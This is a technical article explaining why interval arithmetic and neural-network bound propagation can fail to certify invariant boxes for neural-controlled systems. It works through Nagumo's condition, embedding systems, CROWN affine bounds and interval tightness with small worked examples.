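# Why interval bounds can fail to certify invariant sets of neural-network-controlled systems

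## Neural controllers, boxes and sets that are never left

A neural-network controller is a trained network that takes in the state of a physical system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and returns the command that steers it. Such controllers are quick to evaluate and can outperform controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. But their output can change sharply after a small change in input, and an engineer can tell little from their weights about what will happen in a state outside the training data. This is a serious obstacle to using them in aircraft, cars and surgical robots, because a regulator needs grounds for believing that the system will stay out of dangerous states.

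An invariant set, which is a set of states that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves, can supply those grounds. Interval analysis, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, is one of the least computationally intensive ways to prove that a set is invariant. Its ranges always contain the true values, but they are often wider than necessary, so the proof can fail even when the set is invariant.

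### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system without its controller the *plant*. A list of numbers x, the state, describes the plant at any moment, and an equation x' = f(x, u, w) gives the rate at which the state changes. Here u is the command and w is a disturbance, for instance wind, whose value nobody knows in advance but which stays within known limits. A neural network N computes the command from the state, so u = N(x), and putting this into the equation gives the *closed loop*

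x' = f(x, N(x), w).

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, study a leading vehicle and one that follows it. The leader alone makes a good first example. Its state is four numbers, two for position in the plane and two for velocity. In each direction, the position changes at the rate p' = v and the velocity at the rate v' = 20 tanh(u/20) + w. The tanh function keeps the commanded acceleration between −20 and 20, and the disturbance w lies between −0.005 and 0.005. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, and two outputs. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

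The network learned from 5.7 million examples of the behaviour of a slower controller that plans ahead by repeated optimisation. That planner steers towards the origin and treats four circular obstacles, centred at (±4, ±4) with radius 2.25, as constraints. The network learned only from the examples, and nothing in its construction forces it to avoid the obstacles, so a guarantee has to come from analysing the finished closed loop.

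### Why simulation cannot settle the matter

Suppose an engineer simulates the vehicle from ten thousand starting states, for one minute each, and sees no collision. The simulations leave out infinitely many other starting states and infinitely many ways the disturbance could vary. They also cover only the first minute, so they can miss a state that creeps outwards by a millimetre a minute. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, make the first point about industrial practice in general, writing that simulation and testing are useful for finding faults but cannot cover every scenario and so give no formal guarantee.

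Computing with sets of states closes the first gap. The *reachable set* at time t consists of every state the system can be in at that time, from any starting state in a given set and under any allowed disturbance. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible. Althoff and colleagues point out that for many kinds of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state. Programs therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and possibly larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set.

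Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, use over-approximations in this way to check that a neural-network-controlled system reaches a target at time T and avoids an unsafe region until then. Their guarantee covers every starting state in the given set, but only up to time T. Any larger finite T would still leave later times uncovered, and Harapanahalli and colleagues observe that finite-time guarantees of this kind do not readily carry over to infinite time.

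An invariant set closes both gaps. A set X is invariant, or in full *robustly forward invariant*, if the reachable set from X lies inside X at every time t ≥ 0, under every allowed disturbance. If X also contains all the starting states and no unsafe state, then every trajectory starts in X and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state, however long the system runs. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) sets out this argument for an authority that has to certify a vendor's controller.

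The difficulty now lies in proving that X is invariant. A continuous trajectory can only leave a set by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to check the direction of motion there. Interval methods handle *boxes*, which are sets defined by a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate. A box for the leader vehicle is given by eight numbers, such as the limits that keep each position and each velocity within 0.06 of its resting value. To test a box, a program bounds the motion on each face and checks that the motion does not point outward.

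### Arithmetic with intervals

Bounding the motion means taking a formula for a rate of change and finding out which values it can have when the state is anywhere in a box. Interval arithmetic does this one operation at a time. To add two intervals, add the lower limits and add the upper limits:

[1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7].

Interval subtraction pairs each limit of the first interval with the opposite limit of the second, so [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [1 − 5, 2 − 3] = [−4, −1]. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their limits. For [−1, 2] × [3, 5], these products are −3, −5, 6 and 10, so the result is [−5, 10].

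Each of these operations is exact on its own, as Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, explains: the result holds precisely the values that the operation can produce. Looseness appears when one operation feeds another. Take x − x with x somewhere in [0, 1]. The true value is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

The rule for subtraction works on two intervals and ignores that both stand for the same number. It therefore allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1, which cannot happen. This is the *dependency problem*, in which interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of one variable as independent. The computed interval is always twice as wide as that of x, wherever the interval of x lies. *Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) gives the same subtraction over [1, 2], again with the result [−1,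 1].

Interval arithmetic also overestimates the ranges of less artificial formulas, though by a smaller amount. In Kearfott's example, x(x − 1) on [0, 1], it returns [−1, 0], although the true range is [−1/4, 0]. The computed range can also depend on how the function is written. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) shows that on [−1, 1], the expression (x + 1)² gives the exact range, [0, 4], while its expansion x² + 2x + 1 gives [−1, 4].

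Moore proved in 1966 that interval arithmetic returns the exact range of a continuous function if each variable occurs at most once in the expression, a theorem restated in *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020). Closed loops with a neural network are far from meeting this condition. The state enters x' = f(x, N(x), w) once through the plant and again through the network, and all 100 units in the first layer of the leader's network take the same four numbers as input.

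### Inclusion functions

An *inclusion function* for a given function takes a box and returns an interval containing every value the function has on that box, or one such interval per output if the function has several. The simplest kind is the *natural* inclusion function, which replaces every operation in a formula with its interval version. All the calculations above use it. The *minimal inclusion function* returns the tightest interval for every box, from the function's smallest value there to its largest. For x − x on [0, 1], the natural inclusion function returns [−1, 1] and the minimal one returns [0, 0].

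Most of the trouble with interval bounds would disappear if the minimal inclusion function were always available. But computing it means solving an optimisation problem exactly, over the whole box, for each output. According to *Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017), this is NP-hard in general even for polynomials in several variables, which means that no known method avoids a steep rise in computing time as the problem grows. The problem is easier in special cases, such as a linear plant with a small ReLU network, where a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers) can find the minimal bounds. In other cases, programs use wider bounds.

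### What a pass proves and what a failure leaves open

To check whether a box is invariant, we test the sign of one rate of change on each face. Where a coordinate is at its upper limit, its rate of change must not be positive; where it is at its lower limit, the rate must not be negative. The computed interval contains every true value of the rate on that face, so if the whole interval meets this condition, the face is safe. If every face passes, the box is invariant. This proof holds even when the intervals are wide, because widening an interval only makes the test harder to pass.

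Computers round numbers, so the guarantee holds only if the program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, as Kearfott describes. Not all software does this. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) state that *immrax*, their toolbox for interval analysis on graphics processors, does not yet bound rounding errors.

A failed check is harder to interpret, because the part of the computed interval beyond zero may contain true values or may come only from overestimation. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) gives a very simple example. For x in [0, 1], the expression 2x − x is never negative, but its computed interval is [−1, 2], so the sign check fails. Written as x, it gives [0, 1] and passes. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) met the same problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. As part of a proof that neighbouring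 trajectories draw together, they needed to show that a certain quantity is never positive. On one set of inputs, the standard expression gave [−5.75, 1.5], which fails, while an algebraically equal expression with the factors collected differently gave [−5, 0], which passes.

Two small closed-loop systems show how similar the two kinds of failure look. Both have states x₁ and x₂, and in both the candidate invariant set is the box where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

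The first example comes from *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024). Position changes with velocity, x₁' = x₂, and the controller sets the acceleration, x₂' = u. On the face x₁ = 1, the rate x₁' ranges over [−1, 1]. The upper limit is positive, so the check fails. This result is correct because at the corner where both coordinates equal 1, the position grows at rate 1 whatever the controller does, and the state leaves the box. The same is true of the leader vehicle, which also has p' = v.

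For the second, take

x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂ + N(x), x₂' = −x₂,

with a network that computes N(x) = −2x₂, which two ReLU units can do exactly. The network cancels the term 2x₂, so in truth x₁' = −x₁. Both coordinates shrink towards zero and the box is invariant. On the face x₁ = 1, however, interval arithmetic bounds 2x₂ by [−2, 2] and the network's output by [−2, 2], and adds:

−1 + [−2, 2] + [−2, 2] = [−5, 3].

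The true rate is −1 at every point of the face, but the check fails because it computes an upper limit of 3. Each of the two bounds is exact on its own, and the looseness comes entirely from adding them as if they were independent. The limit is higher than the 1 computed for the first system, even though trajectories of that system do leave its box.

Such a check is sound but not complete, meaning that it never certifies a box that isn't invariant but can fail to certify one that is. All of the incompleteness comes from the gap between the inclusion function used and the minimal one. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove, in their paper on forward invariance, that with the minimal inclusion function a box passes if and only if it is invariant, so a failure proves that the box is not invariant. With any wider bound, a failure leaves the question open. Some verifiers distinguish these two kinds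 of failure. For example, α,β-CROWN, which Song and colleagues use, returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and it returns "false" only when it has established that some state in the box violates the condition. A single interval evaluation fails in both the "false" and "unknown" cases, without distinguishing between them.

### Why use boxes at all

Other shapes give tighter bounds. Zonotopes, which are sums of line segments, stay zonotopes under any linear map. A rotated box is no longer a box, and enclosing it in a new one adds extra space. The wrapping effect is the repetition of this over time. Polytopes can have any flat-sided convex shape, but according to the comparison by Althoff and colleagues, the computation needed to add two of them can grow exponentially with the number of states. Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval, are even tighter but take more computation.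 Methods that solve an equation on a grid over the state space can handle complicated dynamics, but a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10¹⁶ points for the eight states of the leader and follower together.

Describing a box with n coordinates takes 2n numbers, and bounding a function on it takes little more computation than evaluating the function a few times. A graphics processor can also handle many boxes at once. In the *immrax* experiments on a neural-network-controlled vehicle, bounding the motion from 1,296 small starting boxes took 0.198 seconds on a graphics processor and 11.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. The limits of the computed intervals are also differentiable, so a training procedure can adjust the network's weights to move a failing limit back across zero. Harapanahalli and Coogan train controllers in this way together with certified invariant sets, for systems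 with more than 50 states.

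## Testing a box one face at a time

The sign check on the faces of a box is a special case of a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. By this theorem, which covers closed sets of nearly any shape, a set is invariant if and only if, at every point of its boundary, the velocity is directed into the set or along the boundary. Harapanahalli and colleagues take the theorem from Blanchini's 1999 survey, *Set invariance in control*.

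### Nagumo's condition on a box

*Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (Blanchini and Miani, 2015) makes "into or along" precise with the tangent cone, which contains the directions in which a state can move a short distance without leaving the set, up to an error that shrinks faster than the distance moved. For a set described by smooth inequalities gₖ(x) ≤ 0, a direction belongs to the cone at a boundary point if none of the gₖ that equal zero there increases along it.

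A box with lower limits aᵢ and upper limits bᵢ comes from 2n such inequalities, aᵢ − xᵢ ≤ 0 and xᵢ − bᵢ ≤ 0. Along the velocity x', the quantity xᵢ − bᵢ changes at the rate xᵢ'. Nagumo's condition for a box is therefore:

- on the lower face Lᵢ, where xᵢ = aᵢ, the rate xᵢ' is at least zero;
- on the upper face Uᵢ, where xᵢ = bᵢ, the rate xᵢ' is at most zero.

Both conditions must hold for every coordinate i, every state on the face and every allowed disturbance. While the state is on the face, the other coordinates may change in any direction. A state at a corner lies on n faces at once and must meet all n conditions.

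The condition allows a rate of exactly zero, so the proof must show that a trajectory sliding along a face stays in the box. Blanchini and Miani show this by adding a small velocity ε(c − x) towards an interior point c, such as the centre of the box. The modified motion points strictly inward on every face, so its trajectories cannot leave the box. As ε goes to zero, they converge to the true trajectory, which also stays in the box because the box includes its boundary. Conversely, if xᵢ' is positive somewhere on Uᵢ, a trajectory starting there has xᵢ > bᵢ an instant later.

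The theorem requires that only one trajectory start from each state under a given disturbance. Blanchini and Miani show that it can fail otherwise, using x' = √x and the set containing only 0. The velocity at 0 is zero, so the theorem's condition holds, but x = t²/4 also solves the equation from 0 and leaves the set. A Lipschitz condition rules this out by limiting the change in velocity to a fixed multiple of the change in state. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (Livesay, 2025) states the theorem for systems that are locally Lipschitz. ReLU and tanh networks are Lipschitz, so the closed loop is locally Lipschitz whenever the plant is.

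### From an inclusion function to an embedding system

An example from Jafarpour and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. The plant is x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂, x₂' = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, and the controller is u = −3x₁ − 3x₂, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. Let us add a disturbance w between −0.8 and 0.8 to the first equation. The closed loop is then

x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂' = −2x₁ − 5x₂.

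Each variable occurs once per equation, so interval arithmetic gives exact ranges. (A realistic network does not reduce to such a short formula, and bounding its closed loop takes more work.) The candidate invariant set is the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose a program bounds x₁' over the whole box:

−2 × [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] + [−0.8, 0.8] = [−3.8, 3.8].

This is the exact range, and it is useless for the test. Over the whole box, a coordinate could meet the conditions for its lower and upper faces together only if its rate were zero everywhere. On the face x₁ = 1, the term −2x₁ has the single value −2, and the bound becomes

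−2 + [−1, 1] + [−0.8, 0.8] = [−3.8, −0.2].

Every state on this face moves inward at a speed of at least 0.2. The pull of −2x₁ towards the origin is strongest at the face, but an evaluation over the whole box also includes states where the pull is weaker or in the opposite direction.

The *embedding system* collects these face evaluations. For each coordinate i, its construction goes as follows.

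1. Take the lower face Lᵢ, which is the box with coordinate i held at aᵢ. Evaluate the inclusion function on Lᵢ and the full range of disturbances, and keep only the lower limit of the interval for xᵢ'. Call it lowᵢ(Lᵢ).
2. Take the upper face Uᵢ, evaluate in the same way, and keep only the upper limit of the interval for xᵢ'. Call it highᵢ(Uᵢ).
3. Let the limits of the box move at these two speeds:

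aᵢ' = lowᵢ(Lᵢ), bᵢ' = highᵢ(Uᵢ).

The state of this new system is a box, given by 2n numbers. The disturbance is no longer an unknown, because only its fixed limits enter the formulas. The new system therefore has a single trajectory from a given box, while the closed loop has infinitely many. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the moving box contains the reachable set at every later time, for any inclusion function. Informally, only a state on Uᵢ could cross the limit bᵢ, and bᵢ moves outward at least as fast as any state there.

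For the example, the embedding system is

a₁' = −2a₁ + a₂ − 0.8, b₁' = −2b₁ + b₂ + 0.8,
a₂' = −2b₁ − 5a₂, b₂' = −2a₁ − 5b₂.

The upper limit's speed b₂' depends on the lower limit a₁, since x₂' is largest where x₁ is smallest. For the box with limits −1 and 1, the four speeds are a₁' = 0.2, b₁' = −0.2, a₂' = 3 and b₂' = −3. Both lower limits rise and both upper limits fall, so the box passes the test.

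The face test therefore consists of evaluating the embedding system once and checking the signs of 2n numbers. Each number covers all the states on a face and all the disturbances, so there is no need to sample points on the boundary. Evaluating the embedding system requires running the inclusion function once per face, which means eight times for the leader vehicle, with its four coordinates. The faces do not depend on one another, and Harapanahalli and Coogan evaluate them in parallel on a graphics processor.

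### Proposition 1 and its proof

Harapanahalli and colleagues state the test as their Proposition 1. Suppose an inclusion function for the closed loop is valid on a region containing the box. If aᵢ' ≥ 0 and bᵢ' ≤ 0 for every i, the box is robustly forward invariant. If the inclusion function is also minimal, every invariant box satisfies these inequalities.

Sufficiency follows from Nagumo's theorem. Since aᵢ' is a lower bound on xᵢ' over Lᵢ and bᵢ' is an upper bound over Uᵢ, having aᵢ' ≥ 0 and bᵢ' ≤ 0 for every i ensures that each boundary point meets the theorem's condition for every face it lies on.

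For the converse, suppose that the inclusion function is minimal and one of the numbers has the wrong sign, say bᵢ' > 0. Then bᵢ' is the true maximum of xᵢ' over the face and the disturbances. Since the rate is continuous and the face is closed and bounded, some state on the face attains this maximum under some allowed disturbance. With the disturbance held at that value, the trajectory from that state leaves the box immediately. The argument for aᵢ' < 0 is the same with the signs reversed.

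The converse requires an inclusion function that is minimal for the whole closed loop. Combining a minimal bound for the plant with a minimal bound for the network is not enough, as the cancelling network N(x) = −2x₂ showed.

### Margin and bounding error

A passing face satisfies an inequality between two quantities, one belonging to the closed loop and the other to the computation. Define the outward speed on an upper face as xᵢ', and on a lower face as −xᵢ'. The *margin* m of a face is the smallest true inward speed on it, over all its states and all disturbances. It equals minus the worst outward speed, and it is negative if the motion points outward anywhere on the face. The *bounding error* e is the computed worst outward speed minus the true one. It is never negative, because an inclusion function never misses a true value. Hence

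computed worst outward speed = e − m.

The face passes when this number is at most zero, which means exactly when

e ≤ m.

The test on each face depends only on the outward limit of the interval. For the cancelling network, the computed interval on the face x₁ = 1 was [−5, 3], and replacing the −5 with −500 would not change the result.

The table compares the face x₁ = 1 in three systems: the two closed loops from the end of the discussion of failed checks and the disturbed example above.

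| Closed loop | Margin m | Bounding error e | Computed outward speed e − m | Face test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁' = x₂ (position and velocity) | −1 | 0 | 1 | fails, box not invariant |
| x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂ + N(x), with N(x) = −2x₂ | 1 | 4 | 3 | fails, box invariant |
| x₁' = −2x₁ + x₂ + w | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | passes |

The test gives only e − m, so the computed speed of 3 could equally come from a margin of −3 and no error.

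An invariant box has margin m ≥ 0 on every face, by Nagumo's theorem. If such a box fails the test, some face has 0 ≤ m < e, where the error e is the gap between the inclusion function in use and the minimal one, and is therefore positive on that face. One such face is enough to fail the whole box, however large the margins are on the others.

When a disturbance adds directly to the rate, as w does here, the margin measures how much larger the disturbance could get. The face x₁ = 1 has margin 0.2, so the limit on w could grow from 0.8 to 1 before the box stopped being invariant. A bounding error of 0.2 would use up the same margin.

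### Nested families of invariant boxes

Theorem 1 of Harapanahalli and colleagues shows that if a box passes the test and its limits then move as the embedding system prescribes, every later box is also invariant and lies inside all the earlier ones. The boxes converge to a final box at which all 2n speeds are zero. This box is *attracting*, meaning that every trajectory from the starting box converges to it.

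In the example, the boxes stay symmetric about the origin, so two half-widths describe each box. Starting from 1 and 1, the half-widths shrink to about 0.80 and 0.40 at time 0.5, to 0.65 and 0.29 at time 1, and to 0.51 and 0.20 at time 3. They converge to 0.5 and 0.2, where b₁' = −1 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 0 and b₂' = 1 − 1 = 0.

Unlike Proposition 1, this theorem needs a *monotone* inclusion function, meaning that if one input box lies inside another, the interval computed for the first lies inside the interval computed for the second. The proof uses this property to show that nested boxes stay nested. If box B lies inside box A and their upper limits for coordinate i coincide, then the face Uᵢ of B is part of the face Uᵢ of A. By monotonicity, the computed outward speed for B is no larger than for A, so B's limit cannot move past A's. The same argument applies to the moving box and its position a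 moment later. At the start all limits move inward or stand still, so the later box lies inside the earlier one, and it stays inside as both move. The limits therefore never turn outward, and each box along the way passes the face test. Because the lower limits never fall, the upper limits never rise, and the two never cross, all the limits converge. The moving box always contains the reachable set, so the trajectories approach the box to which it converges.

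The argument requires monotonicity. For example, suppose a program bounds the rate of x' = −x exactly on boxes of half-width 0.9 or more, but with an error of 1 on smaller boxes. The box from −1 to 1 passes the test and begins to shrink. Just below half-width 0.9, the computed outward speed jumps to about 0.1 and the test fails, although the smaller boxes are also invariant. Something similar could happen when a program computes a new affine bound (a pair of linear functions, one below and one above the network's output) for each box, because the new bound need not be tighter. Reusing one affine bound that is valid on a region containing all the boxes avoids the problem. Running the face test again on each new box also works, because Proposition 1 holds without monotonicity. Repeating the test also protects against inaccuracy in the numerical method that moves the limits.

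Running the embedding system backward in time enlarges the boxes. As long as the face test passes and the box stays within the region where the inclusion function is valid, each larger box is invariant, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the same limit box. Harapanahalli and colleagues stop the backward run when the test fails. They obtained 93 nested sets for the leader and follower by running the system forward and backward in time from one certified set.

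The backward run does not always find the largest invariant box. In the example, it stops after about 0.06 time units, at half-widths of roughly 1.01 and 1.21, when the speed on the x₁ faces reaches zero. But the box with half-widths 100 and 60 also passes, with b₁' = −139.2 and b₂' = −100. The run follows a single path through the space of boxes, and starting from a box with different proportions can reach a much larger one. Certified boxes can also be combined, since the union and intersection of two invariant sets are invariant, as Blanchini and Miani note. For example, the box with half-widths 1 and 1 and the box with half-widths 2 and 0.9 both pass, so their union is an invariant cross.

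### The older approach with decomposition functions

*Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) proved the same nesting and convergence for systems given by explicit formulas, three years before this work on neural controllers. Instead of an inclusion function, it uses a *decomposition function* d(x, x̂), which takes two copies of the state. This function equals the true velocity when the copies coincide. Its i-th component never decreases when another coordinate of x grows, and never increases when any coordinate of x̂ grows. (The disturbance also has two copies, with the same roles.) The lower limits of a box move at velocity d(a, b) and the upper limits at d(b, a). For x₂' = −2x₁ − 5x₂, the decomposition function −2x̂₁ − 5x₂ yields the equations for a₂' and b₂' above.

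Abate and Coogan look for invariant boxes by solving the 2n equations that set all the speeds to zero. One of their examples is

x₁' = −x₁ − x₁³ − x₂ − w, x₂' = x₁ − x₂ − x₂³ + w³,

with w between −2 and 2. The solution is a box with half-widths 1.37 and 1.95, and trajectories from anywhere in the plane converge to it. They also apply the test to the plant with time reversed. If a box is invariant for the reversed motion, no trajectory of the original system can enter it from outside. In their case study, trajectories converge to a square of half-width 1.36 and can never enter a smaller one of half-width 0.59, so every trajectory that starts outside the smaller square ends up close to the frame between the two.

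Finding a good decomposition function is the weak point of this approach. A standard recipe builds one from limits on the partial derivatives, but the resulting bounds can be very loose. Abate and Coogan apply the recipe to x₁' = x₂² + 2, using derivative limits that hold for x₂ between −5 and 5. For x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, the true range of x₁' is [2, 2.25]. The recipe's function gives [−7.75, 12.25] on this interval, while one they construct by hand gives [1.75, 2.25]. On a lower face, the bounding errors would be 9.75 and 0.25, respectively.

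Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020) proved in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* that a best decomposition function always exists if the velocity is Lipschitz. It takes the true minimum of xᵢ' over the lower face and the true maximum over the upper face, so it gives the same embedding system as the minimal inclusion function. Like that function, it requires solving an optimisation problem at each evaluation. They consider it impractical in general beyond verification by simulation, though they find closed formulas in some examples.

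For neural controllers, the main advantage of inclusion functions over decomposition functions is that they need not be *thin*. A thin inclusion function returns the exact value when the box shrinks to a single point. Decomposition functions are thin by definition, but an affine bound on a network over a fixed region usually isn't, because a gap can remain between the upper and lower linear functions even at a single state. Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that neither Proposition 1 nor Theorem 1 requires thinness.

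The gap can still prevent the method from finding smaller invariant boxes. Suppose the example has no disturbance, so that every trajectory converges to the origin, and the program can bound x₁' only to within ±0.8. The embedding system is the same as before, and the nested boxes again stop at half-widths 0.5 and 0.2. At that limit, the true margin on the face x₁ = 0.5 is 0.8, so the bounding error reduces the computed margin to zero. Smaller invariant boxes exist all the way down to the origin, but this forward run cannot reach them without a tighter bound.

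## Bounding the neural network over a box

The controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂ in the disturbed example was simple enough to substitute into the plant's equations by hand. For a network like the leader vehicle's, a program has to bound the output over a box or face before bounding the motion there. It can propagate either an interval for each unit (interval bound propagation) or linear functions of the state (affine bounds) through the network.

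A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to compare the two methods:

N(y) = relu(y + 1) − relu(y/2 + 1), for y between −s and s.

If s is at most 1, neither ReLU receives a negative input, so both return their input unchanged. The network then computes N(y) = (y + 1) − (y/2 + 1) = y/2, and its true range is [−s/2, s/2].

### Interval bound propagation

A network alternates linear layers, which multiply by a weight matrix W and add a bias b, with layers of ReLUs. Interval bound propagation encloses the values after each layer in a box and uses that box as the input to the next layer. It is convenient to describe a box by its centre c and its radius r, which is half its width in each coordinate. The rules are:

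- after a linear layer, the new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights;
- after a ReLU, the new lower limit is the ReLU of the old lower limit, and the new upper limit is the ReLU of the old upper limit.

Each rule gives the tightest possible box for its layer, and the whole computation costs about as much as evaluating the network twice. In the example with s ≤ 1, the first ReLU's output lies in [1 − s, 1 + s] and the second's in [1 − s/2, 1 + s/2]. Both intervals are exact. Subtracting them gives

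[1 − s, 1 + s] − [1 − s/2, 1 + s/2] = [−3s/2, 3s/2],

which is three times as wide as the true range, however small s is. To reach the upper limit 3s/2, the first ReLU would need y = s while the second had y = −s. This is the dependency problem again, now inside the network. A box records the limits of each unit but not the fact that all the units respond to the same input.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how this can prevent a proof. A small classifier is correct for every input in a square if the difference between two of its outputs is always negative. The largest true difference is −0.3, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.6, so it cannot certify the classifier.

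### Affine bounds

The two linear functions of an affine bound track how each unit depends on the state, so opposing contributions can cancel. CROWN is the best-known method for computing such bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain it in detail for control engineers in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

Linear layers need no approximation, so we only need to decide how to bound each ReLU. Let its input z lie between l and u.

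- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0. Both are linear, so the bound is exact.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU has a kink inside the interval. The upper bound is the chord, the straight line joining the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower bound is a line αz through the origin, with any slope α between 0 and 1.

The size of the chord's error follows from a short calculation. Write the input interval as [c − r, c + r]. It contains the kink in its interior exactly when r > |c|. The chord rises from 0 to c + r over a distance 2r, so its slope is (c + r)/(2r). It touches the ReLU at both ends, and in between the gap widens up to the kink at z = 0 and then narrows again. At the kink the ReLU is 0 and the chord has climbed for a distance r − c, which makes the largest gap

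(c + r)(r − c)/(2r) = (r² − c²)/(2r).

The gap is zero when r ≤ |c|. Once the interval extends past the kink, the gap at first grows about as fast as r, and for very wide intervals it approaches r/2. If the kink is at the centre (c = 0), the gap is r/2 for every r.

To bound a whole network, CROWN works backwards from the quantity of interest.

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
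2. For an upper bound, replace each ReLU that has a positive weight by its chord and each one that has a negative weight by its lower line. For a lower bound, do the reverse.
3. Substitute the linear layer that feeds these ReLUs. The result is a weighted sum of the ReLUs one layer earlier.
4. Repeat until only the state is left.

A linear function takes its largest and smallest values over a box at corners, so its numerical limits are easy to compute. Step 2 needs the limits l and u for every ReLU. According to Li and colleagues, the tightest of the simple ways to get them is to run the same procedure on each unit's input, layer by layer. A single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. For smooth functions such as tanh, tangents and chords replace the ReLU's two lines.

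In the example with s ≤ 1, both ReLUs are linear on the box, and the method returns y/2 as both the lower and the upper bound. This is exact. Now let s = 1.6. The input of the first ReLU lies in [−0.6, 2.6], so c = 1, r = 1.6 and the chord's largest gap is 1.56/3.2 = 0.4875. The second ReLU's input lies in [0.2, 1.8] and needs no approximation. A common rule for the lower line is to choose α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area under the ReLU. Here that is α = 1, and

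N(y) ≥ (y + 1) − (y/2 + 1) = y/2 ≥ −0.8.

The true minimum is −0.5, at y = −1, where the first ReLU switches off. As y decreases further, the output rises again, but the linear bound keeps falling. The upper limit, 0.8, is still exact because the chord meets the ReLU at the end of the interval.

| s | True range | Interval propagation | Affine bound (α = 1) | Chord's largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
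| 0.5 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−0.25, 0.25] | 0 |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 |
| 1.6 | [−0.5, 0.8] | [−1.8, 2.4] | [−0.8, 0.8] | 0.4875 |
| 2 | [−0.5, 1] | [−2, 3] | [−1, 1] | 0.75 |

The slope α is free, and setting α = 1/2 removes the error. The lower bound is then (y + 1)/2 − (y/2 + 1) = −1/2 for every y, which is the true minimum. The method α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent.

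Affine bounds can be looser than interval bounds. The network relu(−y) − relu(y) equals −y, and on [−1, 1] interval propagation gives the exact range, [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. But both ReLUs have their kinks at the centre of the box, and with α = 1 the upper affine bound is (1 − y)/2 − y, which reaches 2 at y = −1. Since both methods are sound, a program can run both and keep the tighter limit. The affine functions are still worth keeping because they can go into the plant's equations along with the state.

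### How looseness grows with width and depth

Mao and colleagues measure the quality of interval propagation by its *tightness*, the radius of the smallest box containing the true outputs divided by the radius of the computed box. A tightness of 1 means the interval bound is exact. For a network of two linear layers without ReLUs, the true radius is |W₂W₁|r and the computed radius is |W₂||W₁|r. Positive and negative terms can cancel in W₂W₁ but not in |W₂||W₁|. In the example with s ≤ 1, the path through the first ReLU contributes 1 and the path through the second contributes −1/2. The true radius is |1 − 1/2|s = s/2 and the computed radius is (1 + 1/2)s = 3s/2, so the tightness is 1/3.

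For two linear layers, interval propagation is exact for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the contributions of all the hidden units have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that if a network with d inputs and d outputs meets this condition and has no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall matrix can be chosen freely. A controller that has to push in different directions depending on the combination of position and velocity may need a sign pattern that the condition rules out.

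Untrained networks are far from meeting the condition. With random weights, the contributions of d hidden units have random signs, so their sum grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. The tightness therefore falls like 1/√d. For two linear layers with Gaussian weights, the formula that Mao and colleagues derive gives a tightness of about 0.125 with 100 hidden units and 0.056 with 500, so the computed interval is typically about 8 and 18 times as wide as the true one. For wide two-layer ReLU networks, the tightness is larger by a factor of about √2.

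Depth loosens the bounds more, because the losses multiply. In a random linear network, every two layers contribute another factor of this size, so with four layers and 100 units in each hidden layer, the tightness is at most about 0.016. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because it changes the true and computed radii by the same factor.

Training does not by itself make a network's interval bounds tight. Mao and colleagues measured several networks trained to classify small images, using very small input boxes on which almost no ReLU inputs change sign. A network trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) had a tightness of 0.001, so its interval bounds were about a thousand times too wide. The same architecture trained to keep its interval bounds narrow reached 0.803, but its accuracy was 63.0% instead of 81.2%. These networks have thousands of inputs,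 and a controller with four inputs and two hidden layers may well have tighter bounds. Still, the results show that a network can behave well in practice even when plain interval bounds can prove almost nothing about it.

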